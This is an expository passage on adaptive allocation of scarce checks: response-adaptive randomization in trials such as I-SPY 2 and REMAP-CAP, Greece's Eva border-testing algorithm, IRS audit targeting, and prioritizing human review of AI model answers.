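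Neratinib, which blocks HER2, graduated for tumors that were HER2-positive and had no hormone receptors. The estimated response rate there was 56%, compared with 33% for the control. If those rates were exact, a 300-patient trial would succeed about 98% of the time. But they came from few patients, and the 2016 report on neratinib gave 95% intervals of 37% to 73% for the drug and 11% to 54% for the control. The true difference therefore had a standard deviation of roughly 14 percentage points. Chance variation in the future trial would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, making the combined standard deviation about 15. The result would be significant if the observed difference were at least 11 points. The expected difference of 23 points is about 0.8 standard deviations above that threshold, which gives a 78% chance of success. I-SPY 2's own final figure was 79%.

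When the statisticians recalculated the chance after all the patients had had surgery, it had fallen below the 85% neratinib had needed to graduate. This is not surprising, because a drug that graduates as soon as its estimate is high enough will often have had slightly lucky results up to that point.

The trial also defined false positives leniently. Berry counted a graduation as a false positive only if the drug helped nobody in that signature. If the drug worked in one of the signature's subtypes but was useless in another, its graduation did not count as an error.

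Regulators later approved neratinib, but for a different use. The phase 3 trial ExteNET showed that taking it for a year after standard treatment delayed the return of HER2-positive cancer. That result does not directly test the prediction from I-SPY 2.

A second graduate, veliparib plus carboplatin, did get a direct test. *The BRCA1ness signature is associated significantly with response to PARP inhibitor treatment* reports 72 HER2-negative patients on the combination and 44 concurrent controls. The combination graduated for triple-negative tumors, which lack HER2 and both hormone receptors, with an estimated response rate of 51% against 26% for the control. In the phase 3 trial that followed, BrighTNess (2018), the rates were 53% and 31%, so the prediction was about right. However, 58% of patients responded to carboplatin without veliparib. I-SPY 2 had correctly picked a good combination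 but could not show that veliparib added nothing to it.

Nine of the 23 experimental treatments graduated, and Berry reports that four of those have since received marketing approval for some form of early breast cancer.

### How much adaptive assignment helped

Across all subtypes, 37% of the 115 patients on neratinib had a complete response, compared with 20% on the control. Berry estimates that the rate on neratinib would have been 27% if the trial had given it to every subtype equally. He therefore attributes 7 of the 17 percentage points to the drug and 10 to adaptive assignment.

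The 10 points overstate what patients gained. Some subtypes respond better than others to chemotherapy alone, so assigning more of those patients to neratinib raises its response rate even if they would have responded anyway. Suppose a trial has 100 patients of type X, who respond 50% of the time to the drug and 30% to the control, and 100 of type Y, who respond 10% of the time to either. If each arm gets 50 of each type, there are 30 responses on the drug and 20 on the control. If the drug arm gets 80 of type X and 20 of type Y, and the control arm gets the rest, there are 42 responses on the drug and 14 on the control. The drug arm has 12 more responses than before, but the total across both arms rises by only 6, from 50 to 56.

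Berry argues that the benefit was larger than 10 points, because patients in subtypes where neratinib did poorly mostly got other experimental drugs, some of which suited them better. That is an advantage of having several drugs in one trial. But measuring it would require comparing all patients' expected results under the two assignment schemes, which can't be done from the response rate on a single drug.

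### Domains and triggers in REMAP-CAP

REMAP-CAP began as a trial for severe pneumonia and added COVID-19 in 2020. Its designers divided treatment into *domains*, each a set of alternatives for one part of a patient's care, such as antibiotics, steroids or drugs that dampen the immune response. A patient can enter several domains and gets a randomly assigned option in each, so the same patient helps to answer several questions.

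Patients in a domain start with equal odds of being assigned to each option. At each interim analysis, the statisticians update a Bayesian model with the latest results and can shift the assignment odds toward the options most likely to be best. They also check *triggers* for stopping. In the COVID-19 domain for immune drugs, a drug counted as effective once there was a 99% probability that it was better than no immune drug. It counted as futile if there was less than a 5% probability that it improved the odds of a better outcome by at least 20%. Two drugs counted as equivalent if there was a 90% probability that their effects were within 20% of each other.

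The best-known result from this domain concerns tocilizumab and sarilumab, two arthritis drugs that block the same immune signal. *Tocilizumab and COVID-19* describes the patients as critically ill adults who received the drug within 24 hours of starting organ support in intensive care. The table combines the group sizes given in *Host-Based Treatments for Severe COVID-19* with the outcomes the investigators published in 2021. The main outcome was the number of days without organ support in the first 21 days, with deaths counted as −1.

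| Treatment | Patients | Median days without organ support | Died in the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tocilizumab | 353 | 10 | 28% |
| Sarilumab | 48 | 11 | 22% |
| Control | 402 | 0 | 36% |

Both drugs met the trigger for effectiveness. The model assumed that they probably had similar effects, which helped because so few patients received sarilumab.

Adaptive assignment seems to have contributed very little to this result. The trial gave one of the two drugs to 401 patients and neither to 402, about the split a coin toss would have produced. The assignment odds may have changed during the trial, and not every hospital offered both drugs, but the totals show no overall shift toward treatment.

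In REMAP-CAP, closing the control arm early mattered more than adapting the randomization odds. The trial stopped assigning patients to the control in November 2020, after tocilizumab met its efficacy trigger. About 27% of patients given either drug died in the hospital, compared with 36% of controls, or about 8 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Using adaptive odds to put 60% of the 803 patients on treatment instead of 50% would have prevented about 7 deaths. Closing the control arm would prevent that many among the next 160 patients, half of whom would otherwise have received neither drug.

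Stopping on a trigger is risky, much like graduation in I-SPY 2, because the result can weaken as more data arrive. *Tocilizumab, sarilumab and anakinra in critically ill patients with COVID-19* reports that tocilizumab and sarilumab passed the 90% threshold for equivalence at a planned interim analysis, but fell below it in the full data because sarilumab had begun to look better. The investigators still judged the two drugs equally effective, which was sensible advice while supplies were short, although the final evidence did not quite meet their own threshold.

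### When patients or care change during the trial

If outcomes in a long trial improve over time for everyone, an arm that gets more of the later patients will look better than it is. The simulations in the previous section did not include this problem.

Suppose treatments A and B are identical. The first 100 patients split evenly, and 30% do well on either treatment. By luck A is slightly ahead, so 80 of the next 100 patients get A. Meanwhile, ordinary care has improved, so 54% now do well on either treatment. A ends up with about 58 successes among 130 patients (45%), and B with 26 among 70 (37%). The whole difference comes from when the patients enrolled. If success rates had instead fallen from 54% to 30%, A would have ended up at 39% and B at 47%. If patients had been equally likely to get A or B throughout, both arms would have had about the same mix of early and late patients, and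 the change in care would have affected their success rates equally.

Such changes occurred in BATTLE-1, a lung cancer trial that enrolled patients from 2006 to 2009. The later patients included more smokers and more people who had already taken the control treatment. REMAP-CAP was running in the summer of 2020, when doctors began giving the steroid dexamethasone to most severely ill COVID-19 patients.

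Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017), in *Response adaptive designs for binary responses*, measured how much this raises the type I error rate. They simulated trials of 200 patients in ten blocks of 20. The treatments were equally good, but the share of patients with a favorable biomarker rose from block to block. The success rate started at 45% on every arm. The table gives the error rates of tests designed to have a 5% error rate. The trials in the last row had three arms, and the rest had two.

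| Rule | No change | Success rate rises 2.7 points | Rises 6.8 points | Rises 13.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | 5.4% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| Failure-minimizing allocation of 2001 | 6.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| Damped Thompson sampling | 7.3% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 12.2% |
| Forward-looking Gittins index | 5.0% | 6.4% | 8.6% | 14.7% |
| Gittins index with a protected control share | 4.1% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.8% |

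With the largest change, the forward-looking Gittins index produced almost three times as many false positives as it should have. With three arms and no protected control, the false positive rate was 17.3%. The 2001 allocation was hardly affected because it stays close to an even split when the arms perform alike.

Villar and colleagues concluded that the problem becomes serious only when the success rate changes by more than about a quarter of its starting value. That threshold seems a little high, because an increase of 6.8 points from 45%, a change of only 15%, already pushed the error rate of the Gittins rule to 8.6%.

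### Remedies

The simplest precaution is a *burn-in*, an initial period of equal assignment before the odds can change. Berry describes a trial of lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug, that kept its starting odds fixed until the 196th patient had enrolled. A burn-in prevents a few early results from tilting the trial, as happened with the Michigan urn. But it does not solve the problem of a changing patient population. Every trial in the table began with a block of equal assignment, and in the example of A and B, splitting the first 100 patients evenly did not prevent the false difference.

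*Analysis by period* is a more direct remedy. Investigators hold the odds constant within each block of patients, as *Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs* (2019) proposes, then compare the arms within each block and combine the comparisons. In the example, A and B have equal success rates within each period, so the false difference disappears. Theodore Karrison and colleagues had earlier simulated trials in which success rates rose by 12 points, and this kind of analysis removed the excess false positives.

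Uneven allocation makes the comparison between two arms less precise. Splitting 100 patients 80–20 gives a comparison only as precise as splitting 64 evenly. If a rule stops assigning patients to one arm, later periods provide no comparison between the two.

Analysts can also include time as a variable in a statistical model, as REMAP-CAP did by adjusting for the two-week period in which each patient enrolled. This works if the model describes the change over time correctly. Adjusting only after detecting a change is unwise, because analysts can miss one. When Villar and colleagues simulated a 24-point rise in a trial of 100 patients, the analysis detected it 40% of the time under equal randomization and only 18% under the Gittins rule.

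The randomization test described earlier needs no model of the change. Under the same 24-point rise, it kept the Gittins rule's error rate at about 4.5%. But in trials of 150 patients with success rates of 30% and 70%, it had only about 60% power, compared with 99% for an ordinary test after equal randomization. The Gittins rule did put 88% of patients on the better treatment, which led to 22 to 24 more successes than equal randomization. According to Robertson and colleagues, Wang and Rosenberger showed in 2021 how to get confidence intervals from these tests that also remain valid when patients change.

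With three or more arms, a *protected control share* offers a better tradeoff between power and treatment. In the last row of the table, the control always got at least a third of the patients. As in the four-arm simulation described earlier, this protection gave more power than equal randomization and put more patients on the best drug. In three-arm trials with success rates of 57.5% on one new drug and 30% on the other two arms, it raised power from 82% to 88% and the share of patients on the best drug from a third to 55%. The unprotected Gittins rule put 76% on the best drug but had only 66% power.

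I-SPY 2 protected its control group by fixing its share of patients at 20%. The lecanemab trial went further and continually matched the share on placebo to the share on the dose that looked most promising. It ended with 247 patients on placebo and 253 on the most heavily used dose. With this kind of protection, the winning drug can still get more of the later patients, but the control group won't consist mainly of early ones.

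Platform trials have a further problem because many control patients may have enrolled long before a drug entered the trial. A drug that enters in year five has few *concurrent controls*, meaning control patients who enrolled while it was available and could have been assigned to it. Comparing the drug with these patients alone is safest, but including earlier controls makes the control group much larger. I-SPY 2 used both, adjusting the earlier controls for time trends estimated from all the arms and giving them less weight. Berry says this typically made the control group about ten times as large as the group on each drug. The adjustment is reliable only if the changes over time affected different treatments in roughly the same way.

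Closing a control arm leaves later patients without concurrent controls. After REMAP-CAP closed its control arm for immune drugs in November 2020, it could still compare the drugs with one another, but a comparison with no immune drug had to rely on patients from earlier in the pandemic. The Harvard ECMO trial had the same difficulty after its fourth death on conventional care.

### What regulators say

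Drug regulators care about these issues most in *confirmatory* trials, which companies use to seek approval, and I-SPY 2 was not one. When Berry proposed a similar trial for the brain cancer glioblastoma, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worried that a separate phase 3 trial might be impossible to run afterwards. The trial, called GBM AGILE, therefore included a second stage. A drug that does well under adaptive randomization gets another 50 patients at a fixed share of assignments, typically 40%, and data from both stages count toward approval. None of the first four drugs reached the second stage.

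In January 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian trials. According to the agency's short summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), the draft allows Bayesian methods for a trial's main analysis. The agency expects companies to define success in advance, justify their prior distributions and generally use simulations to show how often the design would reach a wrong conclusion. Companies that borrow data from earlier trials should also consider how relevant and reliable the data are. Similar questions arise when a platform trial reuses old controls. The summary does not discuss response-adaptive randomization.

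The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug rules across countries, addresses it directly in a draft guideline called E20. ICH endorsed the draft for consultation in June 2025, and the FDA issued it that September, marked "Not for implementation." ICH does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* names a guideline on good clinical practice as the one adopted in June 2026, and RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reports that ICH adopted one on drug stability in November.

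FDA's draft *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) cautiously allows response-adaptive randomization. It acknowledges that fewer participants may receive an inferior treatment, but calls time trends "perhaps most concerning" among the drawbacks. It advises companies to consider how long the trial will last and how likely care is to change, and mentions a fast-moving infectious disease as a risky case. It also raises the less familiar objection that favoring the most effective arm may leave too few patients on a slightly less effective treatment with a better balance of benefits and risks. The draft discourages predictable rules such as the original play-the-winner.

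One approach E20 suggests is to change the odds only once or a few times and to combine the stages with weights fixed in advance. With two equally weighted stages, the statistician calculates a test statistic for each stage separately, z₁ and z₂, and uses

z = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

If the treatments are equally good, each stage's statistic is approximately standard normal whatever the allocation odds in that stage, and so is z. For example, stage results of 1.5 and 1.4 give a z of 2.05, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. A change between stages affects both arms alike, so it cannot create a false difference. The draft also allows randomization tests, with a warning about their power.

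The draft E20 guideline requires a "clear and compelling justification" for any adaptive design. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that drug companies and European industry groups objected that they would have to do more to justify an adaptive design than an ordinary one. Their objection is reasonable for simple adaptations, and the draft says that a well-planned option to stop early may add very little uncertainty. For response-adaptive randomization, the extra burden seems fair because equal randomization protects against time trends without any special analysis.

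## Border tests in Greece and tax audits in the United States

Unlike a treatment assignment in a drug trial, a border test or a tax audit itself prevents harm. An infected traveler who tests positive can stay away from other people, but one who enters untested may infect them. Greece in 2020 had far more arriving travelers than it could test, and the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had far more tax returns than it could audit. Researchers designed adaptive rules for choosing which travelers to test and which returns to audit.

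### How Eva chose whom to test

Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020 with far fewer COVID-19 tests than visitors. In August and September, about 42,000 households filled in arrival forms each day. Border staff could do about 5,400 tests a day, enough for roughly 17% of arrivals, and about 2 in 1,000 tests came back positive. The government had planned to test arrivals at random, but from August 6 to November 1 it used an algorithm called Eva to choose whom to test at all 40 points of entry. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) describes how Eva worked.

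Each household gave its country, region, age group and gender at least 24 hours before arrival. Eva used these to sort travelers into *types*, which served as the arms. Each country started as one type. Once a week, Eva ran a regression on the latest two weeks of results to find places whose travelers tested positive more often than others from the same country, and made those places separate types. Age and gender never helped, probably because one person filled in the form for the whole household.

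With so few infections, a country's own test results were a poor guide to its infection rate. On September 1, simply assuming that nobody from any country was infected would have given a smaller average error than using each country's observed rate. Eva therefore pooled information with a method called *empirical Bayes*. It used the results from all countries under the same entry rules to estimate a typical infection rate and how much the rate varied between types. The estimate for each type was then

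(a + positives) / (a + b + tests)

where a/(a + b) is the typical rate and a + b is the number of tests that the pooled information counts for. Suppose the typical rate is 0.2% and the pooled information counts for 200 tests, so a is 0.4. A type with 1 positive in 50 tests has an observed rate of 2%, but its pooled estimate is only 0.56%. A type with 100 positives in 5,000 tests also has an observed rate of 2%, and its pooled estimate is 1.93%.

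Eva then gave each type an *optimistic Gittins index*, a simpler version of the index described earlier for clinical trials. If θ is the type's true infection rate and m is the estimate, the index λ is the solution of

λ = (1 − γ)m + γE[max(θ, λ)]

where γ is the weight of each later test relative to the one before. Like the original index, this compares the uncertain type with one whose rate is known, here λ. The simplification is to assume that a single test would reveal θ exactly, so that every later test could go to whichever type had the higher rate. That assumption is what makes the index optimistic. With γ = 0.9, a type with 1 positive in 200 tests has an index of about 1.0%, and a type with 10 positives in 2,000 tests has an index of about 0.7%. Both have an estimated rate of 0.5%, but the less tested type gets the next test.

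Results took up to two days to come back. In *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, the same team adds that some remote ports had no reliable internet connection, so Eva had to choose each day's tests in advance. Because the ordinary index would not change during the day, thousands of tests would go to the same type. To prevent this, Eva counted each pending test as part positive and part negative, using the current estimate to set the fractions. In the example, each pending test counts as 0.005 of a positive and 0.995 of a negative. After 1,800 pending tests, the estimate would still be 0.5%, but the index would have fallen from 1.0% to 0.7%, so other types would have been tested too.

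Eva's designers also had it discard results more than 16 days old and treat its estimates as less certain than the formula implied. They adjusted this so that every type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests every two weeks. They considered that roughly enough to distinguish an infection rate of 0.5%, the usual threshold for discussing tighter entry rules, from a rate of 0.1%. This seems a little optimistic, because at a rate of 0.5%, 500 tests produce at most one positive about 29% of the time.

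Each port had its own limit on tests. After picking a type, Eva assigned the test to a traveler of that type at the port with the most tests left. This kept tests available at small ports for travelers from countries that rarely appeared elsewhere. Eva chose at random among travelers of the same type at the same port.

### How many more infections it found

Bastani and colleagues estimate that Greece found 1.85 times as many infected travelers in August and September as it would have with random testing. They calculated this from Eva's results because Greece never ran Eva and random testing side by side. The calculation used inverse probability weighting, the method described earlier for correcting estimates from adaptive trials.

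Suppose six times as many travelers come from country Y as from country X. With Eva, 60% of arrivals from X are tested and 12 are found infected, while 10% of arrivals from Y are tested and 1 is found infected. Random testing with the same number of tests would reach about 17% of all travelers. It would detect about 12 × 17/60 = 3.4 infected travelers from X and 1 × 17/10 = 1.7 from Y, or 5.1 in total, compared with 13 under Eva.

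This works because Eva picked travelers at random within each country and port, so the untested travelers from a country should have been infected about as often as the tested ones. The result is still imprecise. Random testing would have found an estimated 54.1% of the infections that Eva found, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. Within two standard deviations of that estimate, Eva found about 1.4 to 2.7 times as many infections as random testing would have.

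The advantage fell to 1.36 times in October, when there were fewer visitors and the share tested rose from 18% to 31%. Targeting would make no difference if there were enough tests for everyone.

Much of the benefit came from learning from test results at the border. In the peak season, rules that targeted countries by their published cases, deaths or share of positive tests would have found 69% to 80% as many infections as Eva. Bastani and colleagues also tried to use such data to predict whether more than 0.5% of a country's travelers were infected, but did hardly better than guessing. Published case counts typically lagged nine days behind the border results.

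*Molecular Epidemiology of SARS-CoV-2 in Greece* used virus genomes to show that imported infections stayed low after the borders reopened. This is encouraging, but it does not show how much was due to Eva and how much to the entry rules and that summer's low infection rates.

### One-sided feedback

At the border, a test does the most good on the type of traveler that looks worse, because that type has more infections. The same test can therefore often both catch infections and provide information about them. About 40% of Eva's tests went to travelers who would not have been tested under a rule based only on estimated infection rates. But the average estimated rate among tested travelers was only about 20% lower than under that rule, because most of these exploratory tests went to types with moderate rates.

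A clinical trial normally records an outcome for every patient, but Greek border staff learned whether a traveler was infected only if they tested that traveler. This difficulty, called *one-sided feedback*, also affects people who review a sample of an AI model's answers.

Suppose inspectors can check 100 cases a day from two groups of equal size. They know from long experience that 5% of the cases in group A are bad. In group B, they have checked only 50 cases and found one bad, so they estimate a rate of 2%, but the true rate is 10%. At that rate, a sample of 50 would include at most one bad case only about 3% of the time, but the rate could also have risen since they took the sample.

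If the inspectors always check the group that looks worse, all 100 checks go to A. They find about 5 bad cases a day, as they expect, and see no sign of a problem in their records. They never check B again, so its estimate stays at 2%. Checking B instead would have found 10 bad cases a day, so after 30 days they have found about 150 fewer bad cases than they could have.

If the inspectors had instead wrongly believed that B had a rate of 20%, they would have checked it heavily and discovered the mistake within a day. Under one-sided feedback, overestimates lead to the checks that correct them, but underestimates can last indefinitely.

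### What a random floor costs

A *random floor* is a minimum share of checks that inspectors assign at random, regardless of the current estimates. With a floor of 10%, they draw 10 of the 100 cases at random from both groups, which on average puts 5 checks in each. The other 90 go to the group that looks worse.

| True rate in group B | Found per day, always checking A | Found per day with a 10% floor |
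|---|---|---|
| 2%, as estimated | 5.0 | 4.85 |
| 10%, before the inspectors notice | 5.0 | 5.25 |
| 10%, after they notice | 5.0 | 9.75 |

By day 20, the inspectors will have checked another 100 cases in B. There is an 88% chance that their combined record for B will then be above 5%, which would move the 90 targeted checks to the right group. With the floor, inspectors catch 0.15 fewer bad cases a day if B's rate is as low as it looks, but eventually catch 4.75 more a day if its true rate is 10%. The floor is worthwhile in the long run if there is more than about a 3% chance that B's true rate is 10%.

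The random checks also show how much the inspectors are missing. After 30 days, there would be 300 random checks, enough to estimate the overall rate of bad cases to within about 3 percentage points. The true rate is 7.5%, but the inspectors' original estimates implied 3.5%.

A simple random floor gives small groups few checks. If B made up only 1% of cases, it would get one random check every ten days. Eva's minimum of 500 tests for each type avoids this, but it uses more tests as the number of types grows.

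### Audits that also measure the tax gap

The IRS has long used separate audits to find unpaid tax and to collect data. It aims most audits at returns likely to owe more tax. It also audits a random sample to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay, and to train the model that selects returns for the other audits. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to see whether one set of audits could serve both purposes.

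Their method, *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, starts with a model that predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find. It turns the prediction r into a score,

1 / (1 + e^(−α(r − κ)))

where κ is the prediction for the last return that would make the cut if the IRS simply audited the highest predictions. A small α makes all the scores similar, and a large α favors returns with high predictions. The method then groups returns with similar scores into bins. For each audit, it picks a bin with probability proportional to the bin's average score, and then picks a return at random within that bin. It can also guarantee each bin a minimum probability.

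Because every return has a known chance of selection, inverse probability weighting can correct for the targeting. Suppose there are 100 returns in the high-risk bin, with an average of $5,000 in unreported tax, and 900 in the low-risk bin, with an average of $200. The true average across all 1,000 returns is $680. If auditors examine 50 returns from each bin, the average among audited returns is $2,600. But each audited high-risk return represents 2 returns and each audited low-risk return represents 18, so weighting them by those numbers gives the true average of $680.

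As in a trial, large weights add noise. If the IRS happens to audit a low-risk return whose filer hid $10,000, that return alone adds $180 to the estimated average.

Henderson and colleagues tested the method on the random audits from 2006 to 2014. They treated these audits as the whole population, so the right answer was known. Each year, a rule chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, at random for the first two years and then using 500 pieces of information from each return. The results were available to the rule a year later. The researchers repeated the exercise 20 times on different subsamples.

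In the table, bias is the average error in the estimated underreporting, and spread is the standard deviation of that error. A "no change" audit finds less than $200.

| Method | Extra tax found | Bias | Spread | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from the random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
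| Adaptive Bin Sampling, more revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, less spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Requiring at least 10% of audits to be random reduced revenue by about 5%. The arithmetic from the two-group example gives a similar loss of about 7%, since random audits replace a tenth of the targeted ones and each finds about 29% as much. The confidence intervals for every method except the all-random one overlap, so the true loss could be smaller or larger.

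Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions did not get stuck here, and it brought in the most money. Henderson and colleagues suggest that this method explored by accident, because the model made errors and the mix of returns changed from year to year. They warn that this may not happen with a larger population. The method also produced a badly biased estimate of total underreporting.

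Adaptive Bin Sampling almost eliminated the bias but made the estimates considerably less precise. Counting both bias and spread, its steadier version was typically off by about 25%, compared with about 10% for the model's estimate with a random floor. For a single year's decision, the biased estimate would usually have been the better guide. Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider estimates without a guarantee against bias "unacceptable for many public sector uses". Their objection is reasonable, because they could see the 6% bias only in a simulation where they knew the answer for every return. An agency could not find out how large its own bias was without some random audits.

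### What the IRS did

The IRS has since cut its random sample sharply, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress. The IRS did about 14,000 research audits for tax year 2015 but, citing declining resources, only about 4,000 for most years after that. Starting with tax year 2019, it used AI models to choose which returns to audit. Under the new design, it picks 1,500 returns at random within groups and 2,500 because the filers seem likely to owe much more tax than they reported. Other things equal, an estimate based on 1,500 random audits has about three times the sampling error of one based on 14,000. IRS officials hope to make up for the lost precision by combining the research audits with ordinary ones.

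A minimum level of random checks covers cases that would otherwise go unchecked, but it doesn't correct for violations that the checkers fail to recognize. For 2014 to 2016, the IRS estimated from random audits that individuals underreported $145 billion of tax a year. It raised this to $278 billion to account for underreporting that better examiners would have found. In a small pilot on returns with incomes above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different problems from the usual examiners.

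The IRS started 30% fewer individual audits in fiscal year 2025 than in 2024, according to Don't Mess With Taxes, a tax blog. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that IRS officials told GAO that with fewer audits, they might not have enough data to train new models or to retrain old ones when tax law changes.

GAO had expected new tax gap figures in summer 2026, but in September Bell (2026) reported in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* that the IRS had postponed them. In mid-November, the latest official estimate was still $606 billion for 2022, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026).

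### Fairness to the groups checked most

Targeted checks protect the public, but they burden the people checked, most of whom may have done nothing wrong. Travelers tested at the Greek border had to isolate for a day or two. An audit can take much longer, and in the IRS simulation more than a third of audits found almost nothing, even with the best targeting.

The best-known complaint about American audits is that they fall too heavily on the poor. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) found that the IRS had recently audited the lowest earners at the same rate as the highest, even though underreporting rises steadily with income. One reason is that the agency does many cheap audits by mail before it pays refunds. Better targeting may help, since the methods that found more money in the simulation tended to select people with higher incomes for audit.

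Henderson and colleagues also tried an optimistic rule, somewhat like Eva's, that favored returns with uncertain predictions. It audited more people with high incomes than the rule that picked the returns with the highest predictions, but it brought in no more revenue. Rich people's returns seem to be hard to predict however many of them the IRS audits, so favoring uncertain returns yielded little useful information.

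Random audits face a different objection, that they burden honest taxpayers for the sake of statistics. In the simulation, the 10% floor raised the share of audits that ended with no change by 1.8 percentage points, or about 11 more audits a year out of 600. That burden is real, but random audits also provide the best evidence of whether the targeted ones are fair. A random sample showed that underreporting rises with income. Targeted audits could not have shown this reliably, because they reveal little about people the IRS considers low-risk.

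Counts of violations can be especially misleading. In the two-group example, before the inspectors notice their mistake, 90% of the violations they find come from A, although B's violation rate is twice as high. Anyone who judged the groups by those totals would conclude that A needed even more checks. Comparing the groups' violation rates in random checks avoids this error.

Another objection to Eva is that it treated people according to where they came from. A careful traveler from a high-risk region was more likely to face a test than a careless one from a low-risk region. Its designers limited the intrusion by asking for little personal information. They left out occupation, for example, even though it might have improved the predictions. Testing some travelers on arrival also seems a lighter burden than the usual alternatives. Many countries made every traveler from a listed country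 quarantine or show a negative test before arrival. Greece required a negative test before arrival from travelers from ten countries, which cut travel from those countries by about 39%.

Leaving a characteristic out of the data does not guarantee equal treatment. Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias* reports that GAO found some IRS risk scores that varied by sex and had not changed since 2001. The IRS replied that it "does not and will not consider race" in choosing audits. That addresses deliberate discrimination, but a score can still lead to more audits of one racial group if it relies on things that differ between groups, such as which tax credits people claim. The IRS may not have the race data it would need to check for this. Henderson and colleagues take no position on how a fair system would distribute audits, and they leave out deterrence,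 though people who learn that their kind of return is rarely checked may start to cheat.

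## Human review of AI answers before users see them

A company whose AI model writes more answers than its staff can read has much the same problem as the Greek border staff. Reviewers can stop the wrong answers they catch, but unreviewed answers reach users unchanged.

If V answers need review and each takes L minutes, staff need at least V × L minutes, or they will have to skip some answers or read them less carefully (*Flow-by-Flow*, 2026). In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) report that reviewing a 15-second product ad made by AI took a median of 4.1 minutes. At that rate, 100 reviews take one person almost seven hours. Some designs still require full review. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), for example, a physician must approve all individual medical advice. Without full review, somebody has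 to decide which answers to check.

### Review value

The obvious policy is to check the answers that are most likely to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, object that this can use up reviews on errors that the reviewer can't fix. They instead rank answers by *review value*:

review value = (probability of error × repairability × impact) / review cost

Repairability is a score from 0 to 1. It is the product of two other scores, one for whether the evidence shows what is wrong and one for how clearly that evidence points to a single correction.

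Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of containing a wrong number, which the reviewer could correct from a table. With a repairability, impact and cost of 1, its review value is 0.60. A second answer has a 90% chance of overstating how widely a finding applies. Its impact is 2, but the reviewer can rarely tell from the evidence what the answer should have claimed, so its repairability is 0.09 and its review value is 0.16. The rule ranks the first answer higher, although the second is more likely to be wrong and would do more harm.

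Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers based on 120 facts from two public datasets, one about financial reports and the other about scientific claims. They planted errors in 360 answers; the other 360 were correct but similar in style. The table gives the values they assumed for each type of error. The last column shows the share of those errors that review value selected in one run, when reviewers could check 20% of all answers.

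| Planted error | Number | Repairability | Impact | Selected for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 60 | 1.00 | 1 | 93% |
| Reversed direction, such as "rose" for "fell" | 60 | 0.81 | 1 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 60 | 0.42 | 2 | 22% |
| Conclusion that doesn't match the evidence | 120 | 0.20 | 3 | 38% |
| Overstated scope | 60 | 0.09 | 2 | 0% |

Reviewing 20% of the answers means 144 reviews. Since 360 answers are wrong, at least 216 of them (60%) must go unreviewed. Ranking by review value reached that minimum and ranking by risk left 60.5% unreviewed, so nearly every review under both rankings went to a wrong answer. But ranking by risk selected about 43 errors that the benchmark counted as repairable, while ranking by review value selected about 102. After repair, 88.1% of the wrong answers therefore remained when ranking by risk, compared with 71.6% when ranking by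 review value.

This improvement didn't depend on a better error detector. In another comparison, Park and colleagues kept the same risk scores and changed only the ranking formula. Ranking by risk alone left 76.7% of the errors after repair. Ranking by risk times repairability lowered that to 60.0%, the best possible result. Including impact in the product raised it to 66.7%, because some reviews then went to serious errors classed as unrepairable in the benchmark.

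### Severe errors that are hard to fix

The benchmark has no human reviewers. It counts an error as repaired if the answer was selected and the public data determine the correction. It treats every overstated scope and mismatched conclusion as unrepairable, though a knowledgeable person could fix some of them. The result is also somewhat sensitive to the repairability scores, which are assumptions. Adding 0.2 to both components of every score erased the advantage over ranking by risk, leaving 0.888 of the errors compared with 0.881. Rewriting the answers to remove telltale phrases cut the advantage from 0.165 to 0.077.

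Half the answers in the main test were wrong, far more than most companies would tolerate. When only 5% were wrong, ranking by review value still did better after repair, but by a smaller margin (0.551 against 0.632).

More seriously, ranking by review value can push severe errors down the queue. When Park and colleagues weighted each wrong answer by its impact, the unreviewed share was 0.668 under review value, compared with 0.549 under ranking by risk. In the run shown in the table, reviewers would have checked none of the overstated scopes.

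Whether this matters depends on what reviewers may do with an answer they can't fix. Park and colleagues give no credit for withholding it or passing it to a specialist. If reviewers can withhold answers, no error they recognize reaches the user. The two rankings then stop almost the same number of errors, but ranking by risk stops more of the severe ones. Repairability would be more useful if it measured the share of harm a reviewer could prevent by any available action. If withholding the overstated claim in the earlier example prevented 80% of the claim's harm, its review value would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44, above the 0.60 for the wrong number.

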